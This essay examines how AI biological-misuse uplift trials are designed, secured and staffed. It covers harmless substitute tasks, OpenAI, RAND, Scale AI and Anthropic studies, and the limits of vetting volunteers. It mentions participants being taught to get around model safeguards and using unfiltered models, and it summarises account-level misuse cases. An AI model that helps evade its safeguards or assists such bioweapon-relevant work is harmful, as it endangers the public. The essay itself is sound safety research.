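None of these studies measured transfer directly. A direct test would mean training people on a harmless task and then testing them on a dangerous one, which the harmless task is supposed to avoid. The nearest substitute is expert opinion. For Parry, Williams and colleagues' *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about Active Site's trial. Most thought that success at the trial's tasks was strongly correlated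 with the ability to construct an influenza virus.

This is evidence about what informed people believe, and they did not forecast this trial very well. The median respondent expected 27 per cent of the AI arm to complete the core sequence, about five times the true figure. The virologists, who knew the work best, were even less accurate, with a median forecast of 40 per cent. They may still be right that the two abilities go together, but they overestimated how quickly novices would acquire one of them.

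A correlation also does not show that practice on the harmless task caused the dangerous ability, since some people may be good at both. Hong and colleagues found that participants with higher scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells, and eight weeks in a laboratory are very unlikely to have been the main reason for their scores. A task can therefore predict performance without teaching much. A driving test, for example, takes less than an hour and makes few people better drivers. Short substitute tasks are likewise less likely than long ones to teach the skill they predict, but they cannot show whether AI helps a beginner who has weeks to learn.

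Eight weeks of practice must have taught participants something, though how much depends on which skills matter. The most direct challenge to relying on inexperience comes from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, in Jia, Bostock and Mak's *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026). People often take comfort in the idea that attackers lack tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to write down. Jia and colleagues object that the term lumps together skills that are easy to acquire with others that take years.

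They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques, such as measuring liquids or working without contamination, in days with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure in order and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills.

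About 94 per cent of the trial's participants failed to complete the core sequence, which seems to contradict this, but the results for separate tasks fit the SecureBio account better. Half of the control arm met the standard for measuring liquids within about three days. Growing cells took longer, but more than half of each arm managed it within eight weeks without a teacher, and Hong and colleagues had expected it to be much harder. Few participants succeeded at the later tasks, which required more technique and more judgement about materials and methods.

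Wrong advice from the models also caused part of the failure in the AI arm, according to Rodriguez, Mak and Admans in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), so the completion rate does not measure missing hand skills alone. But the control arm did about as badly without AI advice, so faulty models cannot be the whole explanation. The trial gives both sides some support, because beginners learned individual skills fairly quickly but very few could combine them all in 156 hours.

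The nine people who completed all three tasks may have been unusually able. If success at assembling DNA were unrelated to success at producing the virus, about 3 per cent of the AI arm and 2 per cent of the control arm would have managed both. In fact, 5.2 and 6.6 per cent managed both and also completed the cell task. Nine people are too few to prove much, but the figures suggest that the same participants tended to do well at different tasks. If so, the trial may have given the most complete training to people who would have learned quickly anywhere.

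"Harmless" is therefore too strong a word for the training, although the added risk still looks small. To show how common laboratory skills are, Jia and colleagues note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that some 7,500 students a year compete to engineer biological systems in an international contest. The trial's 153 beginners seem to add little to that supply, since one year's degrees outnumber them by more than 850 to one.

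The comparison with an ordinary course has limits, because such a course does not arrange its exercises to resemble making a virus and does not usually give students unfiltered AI models. Even if all the materials are safe, a participant might learn which skills belong together and how to get technical help from a model. Researchers could reduce this risk by making the tasks less connected or leaving out a key step, but they would learn less about whether AI helps with the whole process.

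### What realism is lost

Active Site gave its participants a great deal that an attacker would have to find. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they simplified some tasks, especially DNA assembly. Participants also never had to carry one result through a complete procedure. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that anyone who succeeded could set up a laboratory or complete a real project alone. A harmless study could restore some of this realism by, for example, asking participants to plan a laboratory for an innocent purpose. However, requiring them to complete a connected procedure would remove one of the approach's two protections.

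Other conditions made the work harder than it might be for an attacker. Participants could not study in the evening, ask a knowledgeable friend or continue after eight weeks. They earned an hourly wage and a completion bonus, and presumably cared less about the result than someone with a cause would. Many also made limited use of the models. Two-fifths of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem.

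These distortions push results in opposite directions, and nobody knows how far they cancel out. Righetti makes this point in his post for METR, and treats trials of this kind as perhaps the best single source of evidence but not a replacement for other tests. Harmless materials account for only part of the uncertainty. A study with a real pathogen would still have paid volunteers and a fixed end date, so it would be more dangerous but not necessarily much more realistic.

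Harmless tasks can still inform judgements of risk. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered Parry and colleagues' second survey lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, while nine raised theirs and 30 did not change it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to imagine a later trial in which 25 per cent of the AI arm completed the core sequence, compared with 5 per cent of the control arm. Given this fivefold difference, the median risk estimate only roughly doubled, to 0.7 per cent. Respondents evidently saw many obstacles between success in the laboratory and a disaster, and the harmlessness of the tasks is only one reason their risk estimates rose proportionally less than the completion rate.

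The approach works least well in studies of experts. Professional biologists already have the skills that Active Site tested, so its tasks would show little about how much AI helps them. Yet *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more to the gravest risks and will come sooner than help for novices. If that is right, the studies that are easiest to make safe are those of novices, the less important group.

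Righetti, too, wants trials with expert teams, including trials of whether AI helps them develop new weapon designs. He expects such trials to be considerably harder to run and to need more responsible oversight. Researchers might give the experts a comparable but harmless design problem. To judge whether the substitute was fair, the researchers would have to know what makes the dangerous problem difficult, and they may not know this for a new kind of threat.

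## The view that realistic tasks need selected people and secure conditions

Researchers who do not know what makes a dangerous problem difficult can give participants the problem itself. Supporters of this approach accept that the task is hazardous and reduce the risk by choosing carefully who sees it and controlling the room, the network and the model. Laboratories similarly use harmless relatives of dangerous viruses where they can, but when a question concerns the dangerous virus itself, trained staff study it in containment.

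Harmless substitutes work least well for planning tasks. An attacker has to avoid notice, work with limited resources and fit the method to an aim, and an innocent project involves few of these demands. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports the RAND exercise mentioned earlier, in which experts scored attack plans on their biology and on whether a group could carry them out. The combined score penalised plans with one serious weakness. A planning task about a harmless organism could test the biology but would hardly test whether a group could carry out an attack.

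Models may also respond differently to dangerous questions than to harmless ones. One of the two models in RAND's exercise refused to answer many detailed questions, and most of the teams using it said they had used ordinary searches instead. The model would probably have answered more questions about a harmless organism, so a substitute task could have made it look more useful to an attacker than it was.

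Mouton and colleagues argue that avoiding research on alarming possibilities could give attackers an advantage. This is a good reason for someone to ask the dangerous questions, but it does not by itself justify involving volunteers, since researchers can ask a model directly. The case for volunteers also depends on whether people using a model get different results from the model alone, and the studies so far largely suggest that they do.

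A defensive task might recover some of what a harmless one loses. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the testing report published with the model, describes an exercise in which five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and the other three did not. The teams with these specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and seven of nine participants said they could not have finished without the model. The exercise suggests that AI can partly replace expertise, and nobody had to plan an attack. However, Anthropic describes no comparison teams without the model, so the exercise did not measure uplift. It also did not test concealment, because a person defending a crop has no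 need to hide. For the same system card, Anthropic asked other people to design attacks.

### How OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific prepared participants

OpenAI's January 2024 study is one of the most fully described examples of this approach. All 100 participants were US citizens or permanent residents, and all passed a criminal background check, signed a nondisclosure agreement and gave informed consent through Gryphon Scientific's IRB process. The study therefore used these security measures in addition to ordinary ethics review. Gryphon also wrote the tasks, trained the participants and supplied the expert who first scored their answers.

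OpenAI gives no reason for the nationality rule. The rule presumably made records easier to check, but it also excluded the many biologists who work in American laboratories on temporary visas. An ethics board concerned with equitable selection might ask for a justification, especially because citizenship is poor evidence of good intentions. How much a background check adds is harder to judge.

Gryphon's training had three parts. The lesson on dual-use research covered the balance between the benefits of research and its potential for misuse. In the confidentiality lesson, participants learned that material from the study could help an attacker even if it all came from public sources, and that they must not discuss the tasks, post about them or save anything they produced. The last lesson, on getting good answers from a language model, included common ways around model safeguards.

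In the AI arm, students used the standard GPT-4 available to customers through OpenAI's API, while experts used a research version that answered dangerous biological questions without refusing. OpenAI wanted to measure the most that the model could contribute, and the experts might have struggled to get past refusals because few of them used language models regularly. About half of the students used one every day.

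OpenAI also had a security reason for restricting the research version, which it considered too sensitive for anyone but the vetted experts. Yet the students had passed the same checks. The experts differed in their professional standing and the room they worked in. It is reasonable to trust people with established careers a little more, and unfiltered answers may teach an expert less than a student. But experts are also much better able to use those answers, so OpenAI gave the more dangerous model to the participants most capable of misusing it.

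#### The expert session

Experts worked at a secure site, where staff took away their mobile phones and a proctor watched their screens. They did the tasks in random order and could use the internet and their prior knowledge. Those in the AI arm could also consult the model as much as they liked. Anyone in the control arm who used generative AI, even through a search engine's AI feature, could be disqualified.

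The model never left OpenAI. Participants queried it over an encrypted connection to firewalled servers in a restricted part of the company's systems, and the connection was active only during the experiment. OpenAI also limited how many people inside the company could access the research version. The students, like the experts, had live, proctored sessions, but OpenAI describes the secure site and the confiscated phones only for the experts.

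#### Results

Completeness improved about as much as accuracy, by 0.82 points out of ten for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI notes that the gain in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if tested alone, without correcting for multiple comparisons. AI did not save time or make the tasks seem easier. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts without it.

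For security reasons, OpenAI gave only the experts an unfiltered model, which makes their larger gain hard to interpret. They may have gained more because they knew what to ask or because their model did not refuse. An automated count put refusals at about 10 per cent of the students' conversations and 1 per cent of the experts', though it included some technical errors. Giving both groups both models would have helped separate the two explanations, but it would also have given students unfiltered answers.

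### What the controls can and cannot stop

Confiscating phones and monitoring screens made it hard for participants to photograph an answer, send it to someone or ask an outsider for help. It also kept the comparison fair, since a phone would have given the control arm an easy way to consult a chatbot. But participants could still remember what they had read. OpenAI found that dangerous biological information was easier to find online than it had expected, so a participant with a good memory might not need a copy and could search again at home.

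Encryption and firewalls protected against outsiders who wanted to intercept the answers or break into the servers. Participants could not steal the model because it stayed on those servers, and a leaked password would soon have been useless because the connection closed after the session. But these measures did not protect against an authorised user who asked a dangerous question during the session and received a good answer.

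The students' arrangement was in one respect less secure than the experts'. An expert lost access to the unfiltered model when the session ended. A student could keep using the same standard model at home, along with any way around its safeguards that had worked during the study. OpenAI observed that people with the standard version spent a fair amount of time looking for such workarounds. Developers close the gaps they find, so these methods may stop working. Even so, participants who use an unrestricted model under secure conditions may leave with less that they could misuse later than participants who learn to get around a restricted model's safeguards in an ordinary setting.

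Nondisclosure agreements and confidentiality training work best on careless people. A biologist who might have talked about the study over dinner will probably keep quiet after signing a contract and hearing why confidentiality matters, but the threat of a lawsuit will do little to deter someone who is prepared to commit mass murder. The company also can't enforce the agreement until it discovers the breach, and by then the information is out.

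To limit what any one person learned, OpenAI based each of the five tasks on a different biological agent and a different process. Each participant therefore saw only one stage for each of five threats and could not combine the answers into a complete method. The design also limited the danger from participants comparing notes. Because everyone had the same five tasks, they could only have improved one another's answers, whereas five people given different stages of the same threat could have assembled the whole method.

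Dividing the task into stages that involve different biological agents gives incomplete protection, because someone who has worked through a stage for one agent has a better idea of what to look for with another. The division also removes some of the realism that justified using a hazardous task. A real attacker must make each stage fit the next, and OpenAI's study could not show whether GPT-4 helped with that.

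### The costs of security

One of the three drawbacks OpenAI names is that it limited sessions to five hours for security reasons, although a real attacker could take months. The limit mattered less than it might have, since only two of the 100 participants failed to finish and the median time was about three hours in both groups. But people who know they have only five hours may settle for an adequate answer, and those who finished early might still have been able to improve their work.

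GPT-4 also had no tools, such as web browsing or data analysis, which OpenAI acknowledges could have made it noticeably more useful. Participants could still search the web themselves, so the lack of tools may have made only a modest difference in 2024. A test without tools would be much less informative for current models, which routinely search, run code and carry out long tasks.

The third problem was money. OpenAI had to pay for participants, software and security, and it looked for savings but found most of the spending unavoidable. It does not give a figure. High costs make it more likely that studies will be small and run by large companies. OpenAI kept its sample small partly because of the expense and partly to limit exposure, so the study could detect only very large effects. A developer could easily be reassured by such a result when the study was too small to detect the danger.

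OpenAI does not mention that a vetted volunteer may hesitate to ask a model the most alarming questions while a proctor is watching, even when the researchers want them asked.

### Whole plans in the RAND exercise

RAND relied more on trusted participants and less on dividing the task. The 45 participants were researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon, who worked in teams of three. Each team had seven weeks, and each member up to 80 hours, to write a full plan for a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. In the main comparison, four teams had only the internet and eight also had one of two language models. RAND used three more teams, all with a model, to test the effect of different backgrounds.

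The main AI teams scored 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale, but the exercise could only have detected a difference of about one point or more. None of the plans was good enough for an attacker to rely on, which is reassuring both about what the participants learned and about the 2023 models.

Mouton and colleagues say that they did all the work on a protected network with data safeguards, and that participants reached the models only through a custom chat interface. They used no classified information and required no security clearances. They don't mention an ethics board or a consent procedure, perhaps because they regarded the participants as fellow researchers rather than research subjects. At Los Alamos, Romero-Severson and colleagues sent their trial to a human-subjects board even though all ten participants were employees.

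Employment is a form of selection, and in some ways a better one than a background check. An employer has usually seen how someone behaves over months or years, can keep watching during a seven-week exercise, and may notice if something changes afterwards. Employees also have careers to lose. But an employer can pressure staff to take part, and an excellent colleague can still be a security risk. Mouton and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 45 participants, beyond the mix of skills they wanted on each team.

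Eight experts then graded the plans, four on biology and four on security. Two worked at RAND and two had links to Gryphon. The others were a retired senior military officer, a member of a campus police department and two people in biotechnology investment. Each assessed at least 14 of the 15 plans, and the group spent two days discussing them in person. Graders therefore learned the strengths and flaws of nearly every plan, while a participant knew only one well. Any vetting system for such a study should include the graders, because they see the best material after experts have pointed out its mistakes. OpenAI's account lists precautions for participants but none specifically for graders, though it had far fewer graders.

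Choosing trustworthy people also affects the results. Mouton and colleagues accept that their researchers may have lacked the knowledge to imitate real attackers, and one team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario. Differences between teams seemed to affect the scores more than access to a model did. RAND estimated that it would need a sample about ten times larger to detect an effect as small as the one it observed. That would require about 450 people to write attack plans, more than any organisation could easily find among colleagues it already knew.

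### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Two years later, Zhang and colleagues, most of them from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, gave sensitive questions to novices under much lighter controls. Ten participants, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one coding task each, either with AI or without it.

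Participants used commercial models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They could consult several and compare their answers, as an attacker could. The problem sets ranged from general science to laboratory work with human pathogens, and the longest task was a virology design problem.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group. The confidence interval, from 2.63 to 6.87, shows that this is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold. The effect is large on either measure, and novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison. On the virology design problem, the control group scored slightly higher than the novices with AI (0.58 against 0.53), probably because everyone had received the most important scientific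 paper at the start.

These results are much clearer than OpenAI's, but they do not show that stricter security would have hidden the effect, because the models were two years newer and the tasks were different. Participants also answered many of the questions by selecting correct statements, which is easier to score than a plan but further from what an attacker does.

#### Reported safeguards

In a short appendix on ethics, Zhang and colleagues report that they told participants not to put personal information in their notes, stressed that the questions were confidential and had participants agree not to share them. The appendix mentions no ethics board, background check or secure site. The researchers used participants' self-reported backgrounds to judge who was a novice, which tested for inexperience but not trustworthiness.

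The platform logged questions to every model except Google's Deep Research tool, and participants submitted that tool's reports themselves. The stated purpose of the logging was to catch cheating in the control group. Participants kept notes in online documents and uploaded copies, whereas OpenAI had told its participants not to save anything. Most of those doing written tasks were in-person staff on hourly pay, so the organisers may have known them fairly well. The organisers may also have obtained ethics approval, but they don't report whether they did, which is a serious omission for a study with "dual-use" in its title.

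Scale AI also points out in its summary of the study that the work was entirely digital and used no biological materials, so anyone who wanted to misuse the knowledge would still have to apply it in the real world. This is important, but the same was true of OpenAI's study, and OpenAI still thought vetting and a secure site were necessary.

Scale AI could also reply that its participants used models anyone could buy. A curious person could have asked the same questions at home, and most of the questions did not concern attacks. This is a fair argument for lighter controls than OpenAI's, especially for the people who did only one task. It is weaker for the ten people who answered written questions. If they had used the full time limit on every question, they would have averaged about 80 hours each on the study, including roughly 30 on the two problem sets about virology and human pathogens.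 Few people with a chatbot subscription would spend that long on those subjects without pay, and the confidential questions directed the participants to problems that specialists consider important.

The study also weakens the assumption that a commercial model is safe. About nine in ten AI users showed no sign of difficulty with the safeguards, so the difference between a public model and one that never refuses may have been small in practice. A study that relies on a model's refusals to protect outsiders needs to check, preferably in a small pilot, that the model actually refuses.

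### What system cards disclose

AI companies now run many of these tests themselves, just before releasing a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven developers, listed such a trial only for Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and those in the AI arm used Claude without its safeguards. The outside firms Sepal AI and Mercor supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. When several companies share the work like this, each can easily assume that another has vetted the participants.

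In April 2026, Anthropic reported two further trials in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In one, biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence had 16 hours over three days to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Twelve of them used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which Anthropic had not trained to refuse harmful requests. Their protocols contained an average of 4.3 errors serious enough to guarantee failure, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Their protocols were also significantly better than the control group's, but nobody produced a complete one. In the other trial, ten similar biologists had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological agent, and graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

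These trials combined several features that OpenAI had kept apart or ruled out in 2024. Participants worked on one procedure from beginning to end, had more than three times as long and, in the second trial at least, could use a model that searched the web. This made the tests more realistic, but it also made careful selection of participants and a secure setting much more important, because a participant who succeeded would have learned a complete procedure.

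By September, Anthropic had added in-house fellows with scientific training to the outside experts for the first time, in its testing of Claude Mythos 5.1. The fellows tried to design an agent capable of mass harm, generally using an earlier helpful-only version of the model. Graders rated their plans only marginally feasible.

The sections on human testing in both system cards describe the participants' qualifications and the scoring, but mention no background checks, consent procedure, ethics review or secure site. Anthropic may well have had all of these and left them out, because a system card is mainly about the model and a company has some reason not to publish its security details. But the September card does list the protections that apply to the public, including filters that block dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass them and measures against theft of the model. Participants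 worked without some of those protections, so readers have more reason to ask what replaced them.

Anthropic's assessment of its models makes these precautions more pressing. In June 2026, Anthropic said it believed that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. No one had shown that the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI kept behind a firewall could do the same. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that organisations must apply through a verification programme to use the less restricted Mythos model for biomedical research. Volunteers who use a helpful-only model to plan an attack should face checks at least as strict.

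Outside pressure is likely to increase the number of such volunteers. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of Anthropic's chemical and biological testing, urges the company to expand its tests with human participants and to develop new ones with third parties. Larger tests would give more reliable results, but they would also give more people and organisations access to unfiltered models. Anthropic could disclose whether an ethics board approved each trial, who vetted the participants and whether they worked on site, and none of this would help an attacker.

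## Whether screening can identify people who should not be trained

Researchers who vet volunteers for a misuse uplift study try to predict what those people will do with dangerous knowledge, perhaps years later. No test measures that, so researchers can only look at identity, nationality, criminal record, employer, stated motives, mental health and behaviour during the study, and hope that some of these correlate with intentions.

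### What the usual checks predict

An identity check confirms that applicants are who they claim to be. The other checks depend on it, because a criminal-records search under a false name is useless. However, it cannot show what applicants intend to do. It also reduces participants' privacy, because the researchers then hold their verified names alongside records of them planning attacks.

A criminal records search shows whether someone has already been before the courts. A serious conviction is probably some guide to later rule-breaking, but biological attacks are so rare that nobody can tell how well it predicts one. The search is also least informative about the people many uplift studies want. A 19-year-old novice, for example, has had only about a year of adulthood to acquire a record. Conviction rates in the United States also differ between racial groups, and employment law may require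 an employer who bars everyone with a record to show that the bar is relevant to the job. Employment law often doesn't cover research volunteers, but an ethics board could raise the same objection when it considers whether selection is equitable.

Questions about mental health are more intrusive and seem to predict even less. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) cites a review of the psychology of terrorism that found mental illness to be no more common among imprisoned terrorists than in the general population. It also quotes the political scientist Martha Crenshaw, who wrote that "the outstanding common characteristic of terrorists is their normality". Clinical tests can detect some serious disorders, which may matter for safety in stressful jobs, but the committee found little evidence that people with any particular disorder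 are more likely to become bioterrorists. American disability law generally forbids employers to ask about such conditions before making a job offer.

Questionnaires about honesty and dependability give some warning of theft and absenteeism in ordinary workplaces, but the committee knew of no research connecting the scores with the kinds of betrayal that concern security agencies. Interviewers can also ask applicants why they want to take part, which takes little effort but identifies only those who admit to a bad motive.

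Behaviour during the study may be more useful. According to the National Research Council, spontaneous attacks are rare, and most people give some signal on the way from idea to action. Colleagues are likely to miss these signals unless trained to watch for them. However, much of this evidence comes from workplaces, where people may see one another for years, whereas OpenAI's proctors had five hours. Alarming questions would also stand out in a study with a harmless task, but in an attack-planning study everybody asks them because the researchers have told them to.

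*A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, a proposal for laboratories that handle hazardous biology, warns that too much surveillance may erode trust and discourage people from reporting their concerns. It recommends training supervisors to judge specific behaviour by standard criteria, with safeguards against discriminatory profiling.

### Why a study may admit only US persons

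Nationality is a poor guide to intentions, but American researchers may have a legal reason to consider it. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, giving controlled technical information to a foreign national counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country, even within the United States. Whether it needs a licence depends on the information and on the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. Controlled information includes some know-how for producing listed pathogens and toxins. The State Department has separate rules for technical data about weapons.

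The export rules exempt published information and most fundamental research, defined as research whose results the scientists are free to share and would ordinarily publish. Much of what participants read would therefore be exempt. But researchers may lose the exemption for fundamental research if they withhold their tasks and require volunteers to keep them confidential for security reasons. The answers of an unreleased model may not count as published either, even if the model learned from public sources.

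Researchers cannot know in advance what an unfiltered model will tell a participant, so a cautious lawyer may find it easier to admit only US persons than to classify every possible answer. The export rules count citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum as US persons. A rule like OpenAI's, which admitted only citizens and permanent residents, is therefore narrower than the export rules require. If the participants are employees, such a rule may also break the federal law against citizenship discrimination in hiring. A fairer approach is to ask whether sharing the material with a particular applicant would need a licence, though this takes more legal work.

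A citizenship rule does not test loyalty. The National Research Council discusses an analysis of about 170 US citizens who committed espionage between 1947 and 2007. A citizenship rule would have stopped none of them, although the analysis cannot show whether foreigners would have been more or less trustworthy, because it covered only citizens.

### An invented example

Even a fairly good screening check works poorly when very few applicants are dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 people apply to take part in uplift studies and 10 of them have harmful intent. A check that flags half of those 10 and 5 per cent of everyone else will flag about 5,000 people, of whom five have harmful intent. Among those who pass, harmful intent falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 19,000. If researchers then choose 150 of them at random, the chance of admitting at least one person with harmful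 intent is about 0.8 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent without the check.

The table compares this check with two better ones, also invented.

| Check | People flagged | Rightly flagged | Harmful intent among those who pass | Chance of admitting at least one in a study of 150 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% |
| Flags half of the dangerous and 5% of others | about 5,000 | 5 | 1 in 19,000 | 0.8% |
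| Flags half of the dangerous and 0.5% of others | about 500 | 5 | 1 in 19,900 | 0.8% |
| Flags nine-tenths of the dangerous and 5% of others | about 5,000 | 9 | 1 in 95,000 | 0.2% |

Cutting false alarms tenfold would spare about 4,500 innocent people but barely change the risk, because the same five dangerous people would still pass. Catching nine of the ten dangerous people would reduce the risk much more, but no existing check is known to come close to that rate.

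To fill 150 places using the original check, researchers running a single study would need to vet about 158 applicants rather than 100,000. They would turn away eight, almost certainly all harmless. This would have little effect on the study, but the harm to those eight people could be significant, especially if an employer hears that they failed a security check. A rejected undergraduate is also easier to replace than one of the few virologists with the right experience.

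The example partly supports both sides. Halving a small risk of enormous harm is worthwhile if the check is cheap and fair, but researchers could reduce the risk about as much by admitting 75 people instead of 150. The risk also accumulates across studies. Over ten studies of 150 people each, the chance of admitting at least one dangerous person would be about 14 per cent without the check and just under 8 per cent with it. That person might still cause no harm, because they may learn little or fail to carry out a plan.

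Polygraph screening has the same problem. The National Research Council cites an earlier report's hypothetical example in which 10,000 government employees, including 10 spies, take a polygraph test. If examiners make the test sensitive enough to catch eight spies, about 1,600 loyal employees also fail. If they limit false alarms to about 40, eight of the spies pass. The Council's committee concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for screening employees.

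### Checks on people who work with dangerous pathogens

The closest American precedent is the FBI security risk assessment for people who want access to select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the US government believes could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. The government introduced the assessment after someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in 2001. FBI staff search electronic records for specific legal bars, such as a serious conviction, illegal drug use or unlawful presence in the country. They do not interview applicants or judge their character.

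The check excludes very few people. The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates this work, reports that 8,902 people had approval at the end of 2024. It granted 4,210 new or renewed approvals that year, while the FBI identified 18 people as restricted. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment, and a court or similar authority had made a finding about another's mental state. None was restricted for suspected terrorism. The number of people restricted each year has stayed between 10 and 30 since 2015.

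Even simple record searches produce mistakes. The National Research Council counted 192 rejections among 31,349 applications in the programme's earlier years. Appeals at that time could correct only factual errors, and 22 of the 58 people who appealed won. The council's committee wanted to keep the check but let people explain the circumstances, because a bar was permanent however old the offence. In 2024, four people appealed and none succeeded.

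A low rejection rate does not show whether the check works, because nobody knows how many dangerous people applied. Employers may have screened out unsuitable people beforehand, some may have decided not to apply, or the check may have missed them. The Federal Select Agent Program reports that work in regulated laboratories has caused no known illness or death among the general public since 2003. That record is reassuring, but it would be much the same if almost no dangerous people had applied.

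Some laboratories add a personnel reliability programme, which may include interviews with referees, psychological tests, drug tests, polygraphs, credit checks and continued monitoring. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, considered whether to require such programmes nationally. Its report *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) lists the qualities its members hoped to find, including sound judgement and freedom from vulnerability to coercion. The members found some of these qualities extremely hard to measure and could not tell whether they predicted an insider attack. They considered credit checks almost meaningless because graduate students and senior professors have very different finances.

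NSABB recommended against a national programme. It feared that heavy requirements would drive good scientists away from the field and isolate those who stayed, which might increase the danger. Many of the people it consulted preferred attentive managers and close working relationships. The evidence for that approach was also largely expert opinion, so it is better seen as a sensible practice than a proven safeguard. *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs* likewise describes combining a criminal-history check with continued attention to changes in behaviour.

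These programmes are hard to copy in uplift studies because participants may be strangers who come for a day, whereas laboratory staff have managers who know them. Researchers can run the same records search quite easily, but much of what laboratories rely on afterwards takes time.

### The 2001 anthrax letters

The 2001 anthrax attacks infected 22 people and killed five of them. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious-disease research institute, had acted alone. He died in 2008, apparently by suicide, before prosecutors could indict him, so no criminal court tested the evidence. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a trusted expert who had worked at the institute since 1980.

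A federal judge authorised a panel, mainly of psychiatrists, to examine Ivins's mental health and draw lessons from it. The panel found that his psychological history by 1980 would have disqualified him from a security clearance if officials had known about it, CBS News (2011) reported. Good Morning America quoted the panel's finding that the information was in his medical record and that officials could have obtained it "had it been pursued". The Washington Times (2011) reported that Ivins had not disclosed his mental illness on medical forms and that officials had not followed up his troubling behaviour.

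Supporters of screening can fairly argue that Ivins was never properly screened. A thorough investigator might have kept him away from anthrax. The panel also concluded, in a passage Lawfare quotes, that only involuntary psychiatric treatment had prevented him from carrying out a mass shooting. This strengthens the case for acting on threatening behaviour.

But the panel knew which man to study. To judge whether a rule based on psychiatric history would work, it would also need to know how many harmless scientists had similar histories. Its members did not think they had found a general warning pattern, and none believed that a "bioterrorist profile" exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012). A commentary in The Hospitalist argued that the panel members' ties created an appearance of conflict of interest and bias. The National Research Council reviewed the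 scientific evidence separately and did not consider the FBI's behavioural evidence.

Even today's FBI check might not have excluded Ivins in 1980. It can bar someone who was involuntarily committed, but not someone who sought psychiatric treatment voluntarily. Military laboratories went further after the investigation. *Pathogen Security* describes a Defense Department directive on safeguarding select agents, which the Army followed with a comprehensive security programme for its own laboratories.

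The Ivins case is more discouraging for a single check before an uplift study. His institute had many chances to notice a problem in the 21 years between his appointment and the letters, while researchers who meet a volunteer once would have far fewer.

### What professional credentials show

Anthropic's recent investigations offer a different view of trusted experts because the company could see what some working scientists asked its models to do. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The biology section describes five cases of research that could help someone develop biological weapons.

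In one case, civilian researchers sought help with a grant application for work at a military institute that would have altered a virus's ability to spread and evade immunity. Anthropic's safety filter blocked the request. In another, a researcher at an institution Anthropic considered credible exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. A third case involved a grant application for poxvirus research at a state-associated laboratory. The remaining two cases concerned toxins and had largely therapeutic aims. In one of them, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of the agents vague in official progress reports.

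Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and all five projects could also have served medicine or public health. The company banned their accounts, but partly for evading its regional restrictions. Hiding one's identity or location raises suspicion, but a scientist in a country where Claude is unavailable might do so just to get access.

Credentials showed that these people could probably carry out advanced work and had access to laboratories, but not what the work was for. Affiliation was also hard to interpret. The link to a military institute increased Anthropic's concern about the first project, but a vaccine researcher could work there, and a university scientist could do the same dangerous experiment. A claimed employer also needs checking, because in a separate weapons case a user in China posed as an American defence manufacturer.

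Stated motives can mislead even when they are sincere. Anthropic cites the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work because nobody had told them the programme's overall purpose. Such a scientist could have answered honestly in a screening interview, passed, and still taken newly learned skills back to a weapons programme.

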